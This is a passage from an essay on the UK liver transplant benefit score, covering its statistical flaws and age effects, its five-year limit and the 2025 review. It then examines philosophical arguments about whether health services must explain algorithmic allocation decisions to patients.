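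In the 2022 update's new waiting-list model for patients without cancer, being in hospital cut the estimated risk by almost half, although patients in hospital are usually sicker. One possible reason is that doctors had transplanted the sickest of them before they could die waiting, and the statistical correction did not fully allow for this. NHSBT set the effect to zero in May 2023. The hazard ratio of 0.55 was already in the methods paper in November 2021, so a liver specialist who read the table could have questioned it before it affected any patient's priority.

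### Older and younger patients

The 90-month review also found that livers from brain-dead donors had shifted from younger patients to older ones. The mix of recipients' ages differed between periods by more than chance would explain (p = 0.00066), even though the median age of people joining the list hardly changed. The ages alone can't show whether this was a fault. It may have been an improvement if older patients had been dying for want of a liver.

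The group behind the 2023 letter investigated the cause in a 2024 study. They used ages and blood results from 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed for a transplant between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the list. They combined the records with synthetic data and modelled the predictions the score would make. Patients aged 60 or over were no more ill than those aged 25 to 49 on three standard measures of liver disease, but their scores were almost twice as high.

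| Median prediction, in days | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. The formula predicts that an older patient will die much sooner without a transplant than an equally ill younger patient. In April 2025, PSC Support published a joint response by seven patient organisations to NHSBT's review of the scheme. The organisations quoted the study's finding that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list would have scored higher than many younger patients with very severe disease.

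The study covers patients from one centre and examines predictions rather than deaths. The researchers suspect that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data make the predictions less accurate, but they did not show how inaccurate the predictions are.

### What the five-year limit does

The score counts only the first five years after the offer. This changes the ranking of the three patients from the previous section:

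| Patient | Years without the organ, up to five | Years with it, up to five | Gain within five years | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

B still gains most over a lifetime, but A now gets the organ. The new order, A then B then C, is also the order of need, and the two will often match when the limit is short. The British Liver Trust tells patients that doctors expect everyone on the list to live at least five years after a transplant. If everyone scores close to five years with a new liver, the gain is roughly five minus the years without one, so the patient with the least time left without a transplant comes first. Narayanan and colleagues put the average with a transplant at about 4.5 years for most groups, and conclude that the score mostly measures need.

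A longer limit would change the order again. B overtakes A once the limit passes six and a half years, and C overtakes A once it passes eleven and a half. The choice of limit therefore helped decide which patients came first. NHSBT's developers chose five years because five-year data were readily available and longer follow-up was not.

Younger patients lose most from the five-year limit. Suppose two patients match the medians in the Edinburgh study, and the younger would live 30 years after a transplant and the older 15 (both figures are invented). The transplant would add about 27.6 years to the younger patient's life and about 14.3 to the older patient's. But within the first five years, the older patient would gain almost twice as much. A patient group warned NHSBT in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

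The limit only partly explains this, because age also enters the prediction of survival without a transplant. If NHSBT took age out of the formula but kept the limit, older patients would lose their advantage, but the extra decades a younger patient might gain would still not count. Removing the limit and keeping age would often put younger patients first, and some older patients with little time left would die waiting. Someone who cares most about need would object to that.

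Narayanan and colleagues argue that people judging whether an algorithm is fair should pay more attention to what it predicts than to its inputs. The liver score is a good example, because nobody could tell from the published list of inputs that it leaves out everything after year five.

### In defence of the score

If the predictions are right, the score sends livers to people who cannot wait. The typical younger patient in the Edinburgh study could expect to live for more than two years without a transplant and would probably get other offers, while the typical older patient could expect to live for less than nine months. The researchers also report that death rates on the list evened out across age groups after the scheme began. Anyone who thinks patients should have an equal chance of surviving the wait would see this as a gain in fairness, and it came from the same shift of livers toward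 older patients that the critics object to.

In 2023 a liver specialist in Birmingham told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and 285 more by other routes. The 133 transplants disprove the specialist's claim, but the figures don't show whether younger patients had a fair chance, because they leave out how many were waiting and how ill they had to become before they got an offer.

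A reader who replied to Narayanan and colleagues defended the formula's treatment of cancer patients. Citing a letter to The Lancet by Raj and colleagues, the reader argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. That could justify a low score for some of them, but it does not explain why the formula should predict that the same patient would live longer without a transplant if she had cancer than if she didn't. The reader's better point is that the alternatives have flaws too. The old UK ranking was also a statistical formula, and critics have found that MELD, the urgency score used in the US, has problems with cancer patients.

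Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced. They worry more broadly that prediction pushes health services towards maximizing years of life, because years are easier to calculate with than ideas about who deserves help. That seems too strong for the whole scheme, since NHSBT kept separate tiers for children and a draw for people with variant syndromes, but it fits the score itself better.

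### A readable formula that patients could not read

A Cox regression is one of the easier models for a statistician to understand. NHSBT put the hazard ratios in its methods paper, and a team led by the surgeon Ewen Harrison built a web calculator for the score. But in 2025 the seven patient organisations still complained that the weights were unclear.

The ratios are easy to misread. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. In the original waiting-list model for patients without cancer, its hazard ratio is 0.44, which seems to mean that patients with more bilirubin are less likely to die. But the model also has terms that combine bilirubin with sodium and with the type of liver disease. Strictly, the 0.44 applies to someone with alcoholic liver disease and no sodium in the blood, which nobody could survive. The methods paper warns against interpreting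 such ratios on their own, but a patient would need some training in statistics to understand the warning.

Experts too can miss that cancer raises predicted survival, because patients with and without cancer have separate models and neither set of ratios shows the effect. Finding it requires putting the same patient through both models and comparing the results, as Attia and colleagues did.

The Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out by accident that a score would decide her priority. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. When she asked the NHS for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found Harrison's calculator and saw how the score treated younger people. To understand the score, she needed a tool that showed how the formula treated her own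 case and a justification for NHSBT's decision to stop counting at five years. A table of hazard ratios would not have provided either, even though the regression is simple.

### The 2025 review and what has happened since

NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients at two webinars in September 2025. According to PSC Support's response, NHSBT proposed that the score should no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a calculator for patients and doctors, and an appeals process that would start immediately. A simpler design would bring cancer and variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses.

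The draft appears to favour a score based on need, defined by quality of life as well as the risk of death. The monitoring had largely left out quality of life. One patient told the seven organisations about waiting more than three years for a liver, and being too ill by the second year to work or do much except nap on the sofa. That patient counts as a success in the waiting-list statistics. The draft also notes that doctors lack well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose, so the new score may be hard to build.

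The five-year limit already makes the current score work much like a ranking by need, so changing the goal may alter fewer decisions than expected. Changing how the score uses age could matter more.

By the end of 2025, NHSBT had put Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford in charge of implementing the review. (An Ian Rowe also co-wrote the 2023 letter.) In November 2025, statisticians were still examining the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In mid-2026, NHSBT's page on the scheme still described the benefit score as the method in use, and so did the paper *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

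PSC Support has reason to worry about delay, because NHSBT had still not made earlier changes more than five years after agreeing to them. Until the new system has been shown to be fair, the charity wants local doctors to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Some patients with PSC, who often wait a long time under the national score, have received transplants through these local decisions.

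## Why should patients be given reasons?

When Sarah Meredith asked how the NHS would decide her priority for a liver, staff told her that she wouldn't understand. Most people would probably agree that she deserved a better answer, but they might not agree on why. Philosophers have defended a duty to give reasons on several grounds, and the choice between them affects what a hospital has to explain and to whom.

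### Fair procedures for people who disagree

The best-known account in health policy is accountability for reasonableness. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed it in a 1997 article about health insurers, as *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* recounts. Daniels had also developed an influential theory of justice in health. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, real disputes over healthcare resources convinced him that any such theory is too general to settle them. Many people agree, for example, that patients in greater need should have some priority even if total health suffers, but they don't agree on how much. The argument runs as follows:

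1. Hospitals have to refuse some patients treatment that would help them.
2. Fair-minded people disagree about whom to refuse, and no theory of justice is precise enough to settle the matter.
3. People who disagree with a decision can still accept it as legitimate if they accept the way the hospital reached it.
4. They have good reason to accept the way the hospital reached it only if the process meets the four conditions below.
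5. So hospitals that ration care should meet those conditions.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, describes the conditions:

- Relevance: the decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
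- Publicity: anyone can find out what the hospital decided and why.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the hospital can change it in response.
- Enforcement: the hospital or an outside regulator makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

The third premise depends on the difference between a right decision and a legitimate one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict, which people can accept after a fair trial even if they think the defendant did it. Likewise, a patient could believe that need should count for more and still accept being denied a liver under a rule that favours benefit.

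The UK liver scheme meets some of the conditions better than others. NHSBT publishes its policy, but it did not propose an appeals process for the score until 2025, seven years after the scheme began. The five-year limit is a problem for the relevance condition. A shortage of longer-term data may justify the limit to a statistician, but it is hard to see why a 25-year-old who stood to gain several decades should accept the shortage as a reason for giving the liver to someone else.

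According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the framework assumes that people will agree more easily on fair processes than on principles. This may be too optimistic, because people who disagree about principles can also disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, some people think age is relevant because the young have had fewer years of life, while others call that discrimination. Restricting the debate to fair-minded people narrows these disputes but does not end them.

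Daniels and Sabin were writing about limits that apply to everyone an insurer covers, whereas an allocation algorithm chooses between individuals. *Who decides who goes first?* applies similar requirements to choices between patients. A patient who wants to appeal such a choice needs to know both the reasons for the rule and how the hospital applied it to her, including the test results it used.

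### Values that are hard to put into words

Daniels and Sabin assume that decision-makers can state their reasons. In the 1995 Child B case, an English health authority had refused to pay for a child's leukaemia treatment. The judge, Mr Justice Laws, said that it had to do more than "toll the bell of tight resources" and had to explain its priorities, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision. English judges have also suggested that public bodies should not have to give reasons for value judgements that are "inexpressible".

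An intensive care doctor who has one bed and two patients may be sure which of them has the stronger claim without being able to say how much each consideration counted. But she can usually say what the main considerations were. If she says she chose the first patient because he was more likely to recover, the second patient's family can object that she relied on an out-of-date scan, even if they don't know exactly how much weight she gave each consideration.

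A doctor can probably give a reason without promising to follow it in every case. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that to give a reason is to state a general rule and commit oneself to following it in other cases. On this view, a doctor who says she chose the patient who was more likely to recover has promised always to choose that way. This seems too strong, because people usually offer a reason as something that counts in favour of a decision but that other considerations could outweigh. Hospitals may well write vague, defensive reasons, though, if courts scrutinise every phrase.

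A formula that ranks patients has to contain exact numbers, so somebody must turn the value judgement into a number before the formula is used. There may be no reason for the exact number they chose. For example, NHSBT's software selects the variant-syndrome list 10% of the time, and probably no argument could show that 10% is better than 11%. An allocation service in this position can say which range it considers reasonable and admit that it had to pick a figure within it.

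A model that learned to imitate doctors' past choices would be harder to defend, because nobody would have chosen its weights and the doctors it imitated might never have put their reasons into words.

### Checking for bias and responsibility

Rueda and colleagues apply procedural fairness directly to algorithms. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A hospital allocates scarce treatment justly only if its procedure is fair, however good the results are.
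2. A procedure is fair only if people can see what it takes into account, check it for bias and find out who is responsible for it.
3. People cannot do this if nobody can explain how the algorithm reaches its outputs.
4. So hospitals should be able to explain the algorithms they use to allocate scarce treatment.

The main example is a neural network that predicts which patients will die within 90 days of a liver transplant. Its designers can leave out a patient's ethnicity, occupation and address, but a combination of clinical facts may still give the network the same information. Nobody can measure how much that information affects the result, so a patient might be denied a liver partly because of where she lives, and nobody would know.

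Rueda and colleagues think hospitals can pursue both good results and fair procedures. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between a bare outcome and a "comprehensive" outcome, which includes the process that led to it. For instance, two hospitals might each give a liver to the same patient, one after comparing all the candidates and the other as a favour to the patient's family. Their decisions would have the same bare outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

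They also do not call for a ban on opaque models. If there are three livers and only three compatible patients, they think a hospital could reasonably use an opaque model to match them, since every patient will get a liver. They are more cautious when some patients will get nothing. The distinction between these cases is less clear than it seems, because a patient who is second in the queue for an intensive care bed may get worse while waiting.

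The third premise is too strong. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that people can detect some biases from the outside, although it helps to know what the algorithm predicts. A weaker premise is that people can't check an unexplained algorithm as thoroughly as an explained one, and often can check it only after it has harmed someone. That still gives hospitals a reason to prefer algorithms they can explain, but a large enough gain in survival might outweigh it.

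When researchers ask the public, many people choose accuracy over explanations. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to give up interpretability when the stakes were high, as in allocating scarce treatments. In another study, most members of two citizens' juries preferred accuracy for kidney transplantation, although they cared more about explanations in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues reply that a majority cannot settle an ethical dispute. They are right, but the findings are a problem for anyone who bases the duty to explain on what the people affected could accept.

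### Do doctors meet the same standard?

Critics accuse those who demand explanations from algorithms of applying a double standard, because doctors cannot always explain their decisions either. Doctors rely on intuition and experience, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from what caused them. If decisions that nobody can explain are unfair, a good deal of ordinary medicine seems unfair too.

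Defenders of explicability reply that the explanation of a doctor's decision does not have to come from the doctor, because her training, guidelines and colleagues' habits all shape what she does. If an intensive care unit rarely admits people over 80, an investigator can look for the reason by reading its guidelines and asking the staff what they teach new doctors. A neural network gets its settings by fitting past data, so studying professional norms may reveal little about why it gave a particular output.

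This reply is more convincing for patterns than for individual decisions. UK liver surgeons all work under the same policy, yet one patient had 34 offers, and professional norms alone are unlikely to explain every refusal. Algorithms also have a social setting that people can investigate, so they differ from doctors only in degree. Someone chose what the model would predict and which records to train it on, and may have written down why.

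In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that institutions can explain human decisions without knowing anyone's private motives. They can show what evidence staff used, which procedure they followed, whether they treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. Hospitals can reasonably expect this of both doctors and algorithms, so asking for explanations of algorithmic decisions is not a double standard.

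Algorithms should arguably also be held to a stricter standard than doctors because they affect more people. A doctor's mistaken hunch affects her own patients, and other doctors may not share it. The flaw that made cancer patients seem safer on the UK waiting list applied to every transplant centre at once. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use when deciding whether to hold people before trial. The head of the company that makes it can influence decisions in many jurisdictions by telling engineers which definition of fairness to use.

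### Acting on one's own behalf

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what people need in order to deal with powerful institutions. Her argument is as follows:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.
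2. People who can't avoid a powerful institution have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence its rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

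To support the third premise, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the employers might have discriminated against him and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have recognized this possibility. Similarly, a liver patient who learns only that her score is 706 days can't tell whether the number is wrong or the rule behind it is unfair.

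Patients can do little to change a score that depends on their age and blood tests, but a patient who learns from an explanation that she is unlikely to get an offer soon might ask whether a relative could donate part of a liver. Explanations are more useful for catching mistakes, such as an out-of-date creatinine result. They also help patients influence the rule, as the seven patient organisations tried to do when they responded to NHSBT's review.

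Vredenburgh argues that people need different explanations for different purposes. To plan, they need to know what tends to produce the result they want. To influence a rule or challenge a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

Good explanations can be hard to provide because detailed ones may be accurate but unreadable, simple ones may leave out what matters, and tailoring them to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions describe their rules in outline and provide free experts to help people use them. She gives the example of an Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts. It assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it wrongly calculated that many seasonal workers had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could contest their notices without seeing their individual calculations.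 A specialist nurse could help liver patients in the same way, but would need to understand the score, which Meredith's own doctors did not understand.

Some decision processes may be too complex for even an expert to summarize accurately. When the stakes are high, Vredenburgh would rule out such processes for distributing harms or entitlements if people have no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. She would allow more abstract explanations for distributing benefits. It is not obvious whether a donor organ counts as a benefit. Nobody is entitled to a particular liver, which suggests that it does, but a patient who doesn't get one may die.

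Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the Journal of Business Ethics in 2026, attack the argument from self-advocacy more directly. They point out that an explanation serves this purpose only if it reliably tracks the truth and others can check it independently. They then argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker, whether a person or an AI, has to discover the right criteria along the way. An experienced nurse, for instance, may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate before she can say why. If she could act only on signs that others could verify, she would sometimes act too late. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to such explanations, because the right would make decisions worse.

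This is a good objection to the fourth premise, since worse decisions would harm patients. It seems to apply more to bedside triage than to the UK liver score, because NHSBT fixed the score's goal and inputs in advance. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that people sometimes have a claim to a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Almost every organ allocation decision raises questions of fairness, so the duty to explain these decisions may largely remain on their account, though for a different reason than Vredenburgh gives.

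### Power that people can check

Lazar is less concerned with what an explanation does for the patient. He sees algorithms as tools for exercising power, and argues as follows:

1. Unless the aim is overwhelmingly important, people may exercise power over others only if they have the right to do so and follow proper procedures.
2. They meet these conditions only if the community that authorises their power can tell that they do.
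3. The community can tell only if those in power can explain their decisions.
4. So those who exercise power through algorithms must be able to explain the decisions they make with them.

To support the second premise, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, nobody can confirm that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. He also argues that people who can't tell whether those in power treat them as equals are not in fact their equals. This argument is less convincing. A patient whom a secret rule ranks fairly can't be sure that she is being treated fairly, but it isn't clear that this makes her treatment unfair.

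On Lazar's view, hospitals owe explanations mainly to the political community. An explanation should make sense to a reasonably competent citizen, but it can cover the whole system instead of each decision, and hospitals can give it to the public's representatives where secrecy is necessary. NHSBT could therefore meet Lazar's standard without telling Meredith anything about her own score. She would need Vredenburgh's argument to claim an explanation of her score.

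Lazar also wants institutions to explain how robust a decision is, meaning whether a slightly different input, or another model that performed equally well, would have changed the result. This matters for a score that runs to five decimal places. Two equally accurate formulas might rank the same two patients in opposite orders, and the patient ranked lower would have good reason to ask why the service chose its formula.

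He accepts London's point that people will take an effective treatment even if nobody can explain how it works. But he thinks they do so because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Allocation differs on the last point. A doctor can pursue whatever is best for her patient, but a service with one liver and several patients can't do that for each of them.

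Others agree that power needs public justification but deny that this requires an explainable algorithm. Rawls's idea of public reason is that those who use political power should justify it with reasons that citizens could reasonably accept. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure infers that organisations should have to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Critics reply that public reason requires reasons for permitting a tool, which a health service can give without knowing how the tool works. Researchers test it in trials, regulators review the results, and the health service decides whether to pay for it. The public can examine and challenge each step. Doctors have long prescribed lithium on the basis of such checks. If the checks are too weak, the critics say, governments should strengthen them for all medical products. They think opaque tools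 can even meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions for rationing.

This argument is persuasive when a tool predicts something specific and the health service has said what it will do with the prediction. For example, NHSBT could announce that it allocates livers by years of life gained, and that it uses a certain model because the model predicted survival best in tests. But if a model turned facts about patients straight into a priority order, with the balance between need and benefit hidden inside it, the public could not learn from good test results why the service had chosen that balance. The comparison with lithium is also limited, because a patient who takes lithium gets both the risk and the benefit, whereas a patient whom the model passes over may get no benefit. The critics are also most confident about tools that carry less risk than those used to allocate organs.

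Buijsman takes a middle position. He thinks people can use opaque systems even for high-risk decisions, as long as the system only supports them and they can still explain their decisions. He opposes uses in which the system largely makes the decision and people just check its output. The UK liver scheme seems close to that, since the surgeon only accepts or declines the liver for the patient the software selects. If NHSBT replaced its regression with a black-box model, the surgeon could explain why she accepted the liver, but not why her patient was ranked first.

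### What people regard as fair

Reasons might also make people more willing to accept automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* with 4,250 people in Germany, selected to match the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applying for a master's course. Some participants read that an official had made the decisions, and others that a computer had.

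The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, every letter refused the mother a place, but the rest of the letter took one of five forms:

- It gave no reason.
- It gave an empty reason, namely that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations".
- It stated the general rule, which took account of how many places there were and how close they were to home.
- It stated the rule and the cause of the refusal, which was that the centres she had chosen were full.
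- It stated the rule and what would have changed the result, which was choosing centres further away.

Participants rated how fair the result was and how fairly the authority had treated the applicant, each on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much higher these averages were than those for letters with no reason, across all three cases and after adjusting for differences between participants.

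| Kind of reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones whatever the letter said, but individual reasons made the gap much smaller. The gap was at least 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason, an empty reason or only the general rule. It fell to 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause of the decision and 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. With individual reasons, the gap in the university case was less than 0.1 points and could easily have been due to chance, while the gap in the daycare case shrank but did not close. Overall, the estimates imply that people would rate an automated decision with an individual reason about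 0.6 points fairer than a human decision with no reason.

The experiment is weaker evidence about hospitals, because none of the cases was medical, the participants judged decisions about strangers, and nobody in the stories was going to die. The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves, so they did not test whether a real algorithm could produce accurate ones.

More importantly, a decision can seem fair without being fair. The empty reason gave no information about the decision, yet it raised fairness ratings for both humans and computers. When an official decided the university application, participants rated the empty reason about as highly as the individual reasons and higher than the actual admission rule. A hospital that judged its letters by such ratings might conclude that it could leave out the rule and mention the regulations instead.

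Hospitals still have good reason to care about how fair their decisions seem. Rueda and colleagues warn that if patients lose trust in how a service allocates organs, public support for transplantation as a whole could suffer. But hospitals can also win trust that they don't deserve. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) argue that this is a particular risk with explanations generated by software. In law, a duty to give reasons makes officials more careful, because they know others will judge what they write. It also shows respect for the person affected and helps her to contest the decision. Having to produce an explanation doesn't make a model more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that the explanations it generates are good at building trust but do little to serve the other purposes that reasons serve in law.

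A hospital could also test whether its explanations help patients by showing people invented decisions, some of which contain a wrong blood result or a misapplied rule, and counting how many of the mistakes they find.

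## Must the reasons describe how the algorithm works?

A hospital that accepts that it owes patients reasons could describe how its algorithm reached a decision, or it could show that the decision was right. Philosophers disagree about whether it has to do both.

The disagreement depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which make the act right. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood because he suspects he has an infection and knows that the donation service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) describes someone who does the right thing for a bad reason: he reports a colleague for stealing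 office supplies, but only because he dislikes the colleague. An algorithm has no motives, so the nearest equivalent is whatever in its inputs and settings produced the output.

### One bed and two answers

Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it, Ruth and Idris. The hospital's policy is to admit whoever would gain more from intensive care, measured by the increase in the chance of leaving hospital alive. A model trained on past records makes these estimates:

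| Patient | Chance on the ward | Chance in intensive care | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Idris | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

Idris gets the bed. When Ruth's daughter asks why, the hospital could give her either of these answers:

- What the model responded to: "The model estimated that intensive care would raise your mother's chance of survival by 8 percentage points. It gave a low estimate mainly because she lives in a nursing home and her kidneys are failing. If she lived in her own home, the estimate would have been 18 points."
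- Why the ground is fair: "We had one bed and two patients who needed it. We gave it to the patient it would help more, because over time this saves the most lives and gives everyone's survival the same weight. Your mother's kidneys are failing, and intensive care would probably not have saved her."

The daughter learns from the answer about the model that her mother would have come ahead of Idris if she had lived at home. But the daughter can't tell whether living in a nursing home should have counted. It may be a sign of frailty, which makes recovery less likely. Or the model may have learned from past cases in which doctors stopped treating nursing home residents early. The answer about fairness comes closer to what she wants to know, but it doesn't mention the nursing home.

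### The case for leaving the mechanism out

Babic and colleagues think hospitals owe patients a justification. In their example, an algorithm has put Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A list of the inputs that lowered his position would not tell him whether it is fair. To show whether it is, someone has to compare his need and his chances after a transplant with those of other patients. Babic and colleagues liken this to how US appeals judges work: they check a trial judge's stated reasons for errors and don't try to work out what really motivated her.

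Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, reach a similar view about choices between treatments. They argue that such a choice should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to see why it does. It isn't enough for a doctor who has known her for thirty years to say "trust me", even if he is right, because he would still be deciding for her.

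In the paper's main example, a patient named Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. An algorithm recommends palliative care over chemotherapy because it maximizes quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine adding a second model that writes an argument for the recommendation, namely that chemotherapy would give Alice only six more months, with moderate discomfort. Her doctor can check the medical claims, Alice can reply that six months is exactly what she wants, and together they choose chemotherapy.

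Knowing how the algorithm works might not have helped her. Another patient, Hal, learns that an algorithm recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton. He might reject the advice as absurd, even though palliative care suits him for other reasons.

This test does not carry over directly to allocation. Ruth may want six more months as much as Alice does, but Idris has a claim to the bed too, so the hospital can't justify its decision by showing that it fits Ruth's values. It needs reasons that both families could accept as relevant, as Daniels and Sabin proposed. Ruth's values matter more to the earlier question of whether she wants intensive care at all.

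Muralidharan and colleagues left open whether justifications should replace transparency or add to it. Some philosophers now argue that justifications should replace it because they promote fairness and trust, and help people challenge decisions, at least as well as transparency does.

These philosophers point out that a model can use race without being biased. If past injustice has left one group poorer, even an accurate estimate of who will repay a loan may depend partly on race. They think procedural fairness means treating similar cases alike, and that auditors can check this by comparing the reasons given in different cases. Suppose a bank turns down a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 because it is below 720, but typically turns down similar White applicants only below about 660. Using different thresholds for similar applicants shows bias, even though either threshold might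 be reasonable by itself.

They argue that the only good ground for contesting a decision is that it fails to meet the right standards. On their view, Ruth's family has a case if she would have gained more than Idris and no case if she would have gained less, whether or not the model used her address.

The argument about trust is that a defence of a wrong recommendation will probably contain a factual error or a bad inference, which an expert may notice. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each recommendation. When they disagree, a doctor should usually follow the more accurate model, but not if the other model's argument shows that the blood results belong to a different patient. A doctor who understands why a recommendation is right can also take responsibility for following it.

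### When a good reason hides the real one

One of Babic and colleagues' own examples supports the view that reasons must describe how the algorithm works. They imagine an organ allocation algorithm that is simple, open and fair, except that it cuts red sports car drivers' chances by a tenth. They use it to show that someone can understand an algorithm perfectly and still distrust it. But people would distrust this one only because they could see the rule about cars. If the hospital had kept the rule secret and written to each patient about need and waiting time, every letter might have seemed reasonable.

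Lim and colleagues compare a model that writes justifications to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Patients would have little reason to believe someone who could defend her bad decisions just as well. A more skilled rhetorician would make the problem worse, because mistakes would be harder to spot. Lim and colleagues accept that a sound justification could be very useful, and Savulescu co-wrote both this paper and the two that favour justification. They think hospitals should weigh the value of transparency against accuracy, and do not claim that doctors may use only transparent models.

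Ruth's case shows why an expert reader may not be enough. Her kidneys are failing, as the hospital said, so a specialist would find no mistake there. The claim that the bed would help her less than it would help Idris is doubtful, and the only evidence for it is the model's estimate. Nobody will find out how she would have done in intensive care. To judge the estimate, someone has to know that it depends on the nursing home and ask whether it should.

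Defenders of justification reply that fairness depends on the reasoning of the person who decides. Suppose a banker rejected everyone with a credit score below 700, without knowing that her software used a cutoff of 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant scored between 700 and 710. The defenders think her decisions were fair, since she applied one standard to everyone. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 had applied, she could have seen that the software was wrong.

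This reply works when people can check the basis for a decision. NHSBT ranks patients with variant syndromes by waiting time, so anyone with the dates can check the order without seeing the software. But an intensive care doctor can't look up Ruth's true gain as a banker can look up a credit score. The software itself ranks patients on the main UK liver list, so no separate human reasoning could make an unfair ranking fair.

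Some standards also concern how a decision was made. Babic and colleagues accept that we might want to keep race out of Tom's ranking whatever the consequences. A hospital can't show that it has done this without knowing what influenced the ranking. They also accept that an appeals court should take it into account if the trial judge took a bribe.

Staff may not need much access to the model. They could run it again with Ruth's address changed and see her estimate rise from 8 points to 18, without reading its internal settings. They would then need medical evidence about nursing home residents to decide which estimate to believe.

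### Reasons for the policy, the model and the case

The hospital's decision about Ruth depends on reasons at three levels:

- Policy: why the bed should go to whoever gains most. A policy based on need would have selected Ruth, who has the lower chance of surviving on the ward.
- Model: why the chance of leaving hospital alive is a good measure of what patients gain, and why the estimates are reliable for patients like Ruth.
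- Case: whether the hospital had the right facts about Ruth and Idris and applied the policy to them correctly.

A good reason at one level can't make up for a mistake at another. If the laboratory mixed up Ruth's kidney results, the hospital can't answer her daughter by defending the policy, and accurate results won't make an unfair policy fair.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk distinguishes more levels. Governments may have to justify an individual decision, the rule behind it, the quantity the system is designed to maximize, how well its designers trained it to do so, and the system's effects on society. Pamuk thinks explanations of algorithms focus too much on individual decisions and rules, and that the public also needs justifications of the other three to hold officials to account.

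The main evidence comes from the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It used each school's past results, students' rankings within their school and their earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Telling a student what would have raised her grade might have shown her only that she needed a higher ranking. People could see what had gone wrong once officials explained their aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution close to past years, and how these aims had affected different schools. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

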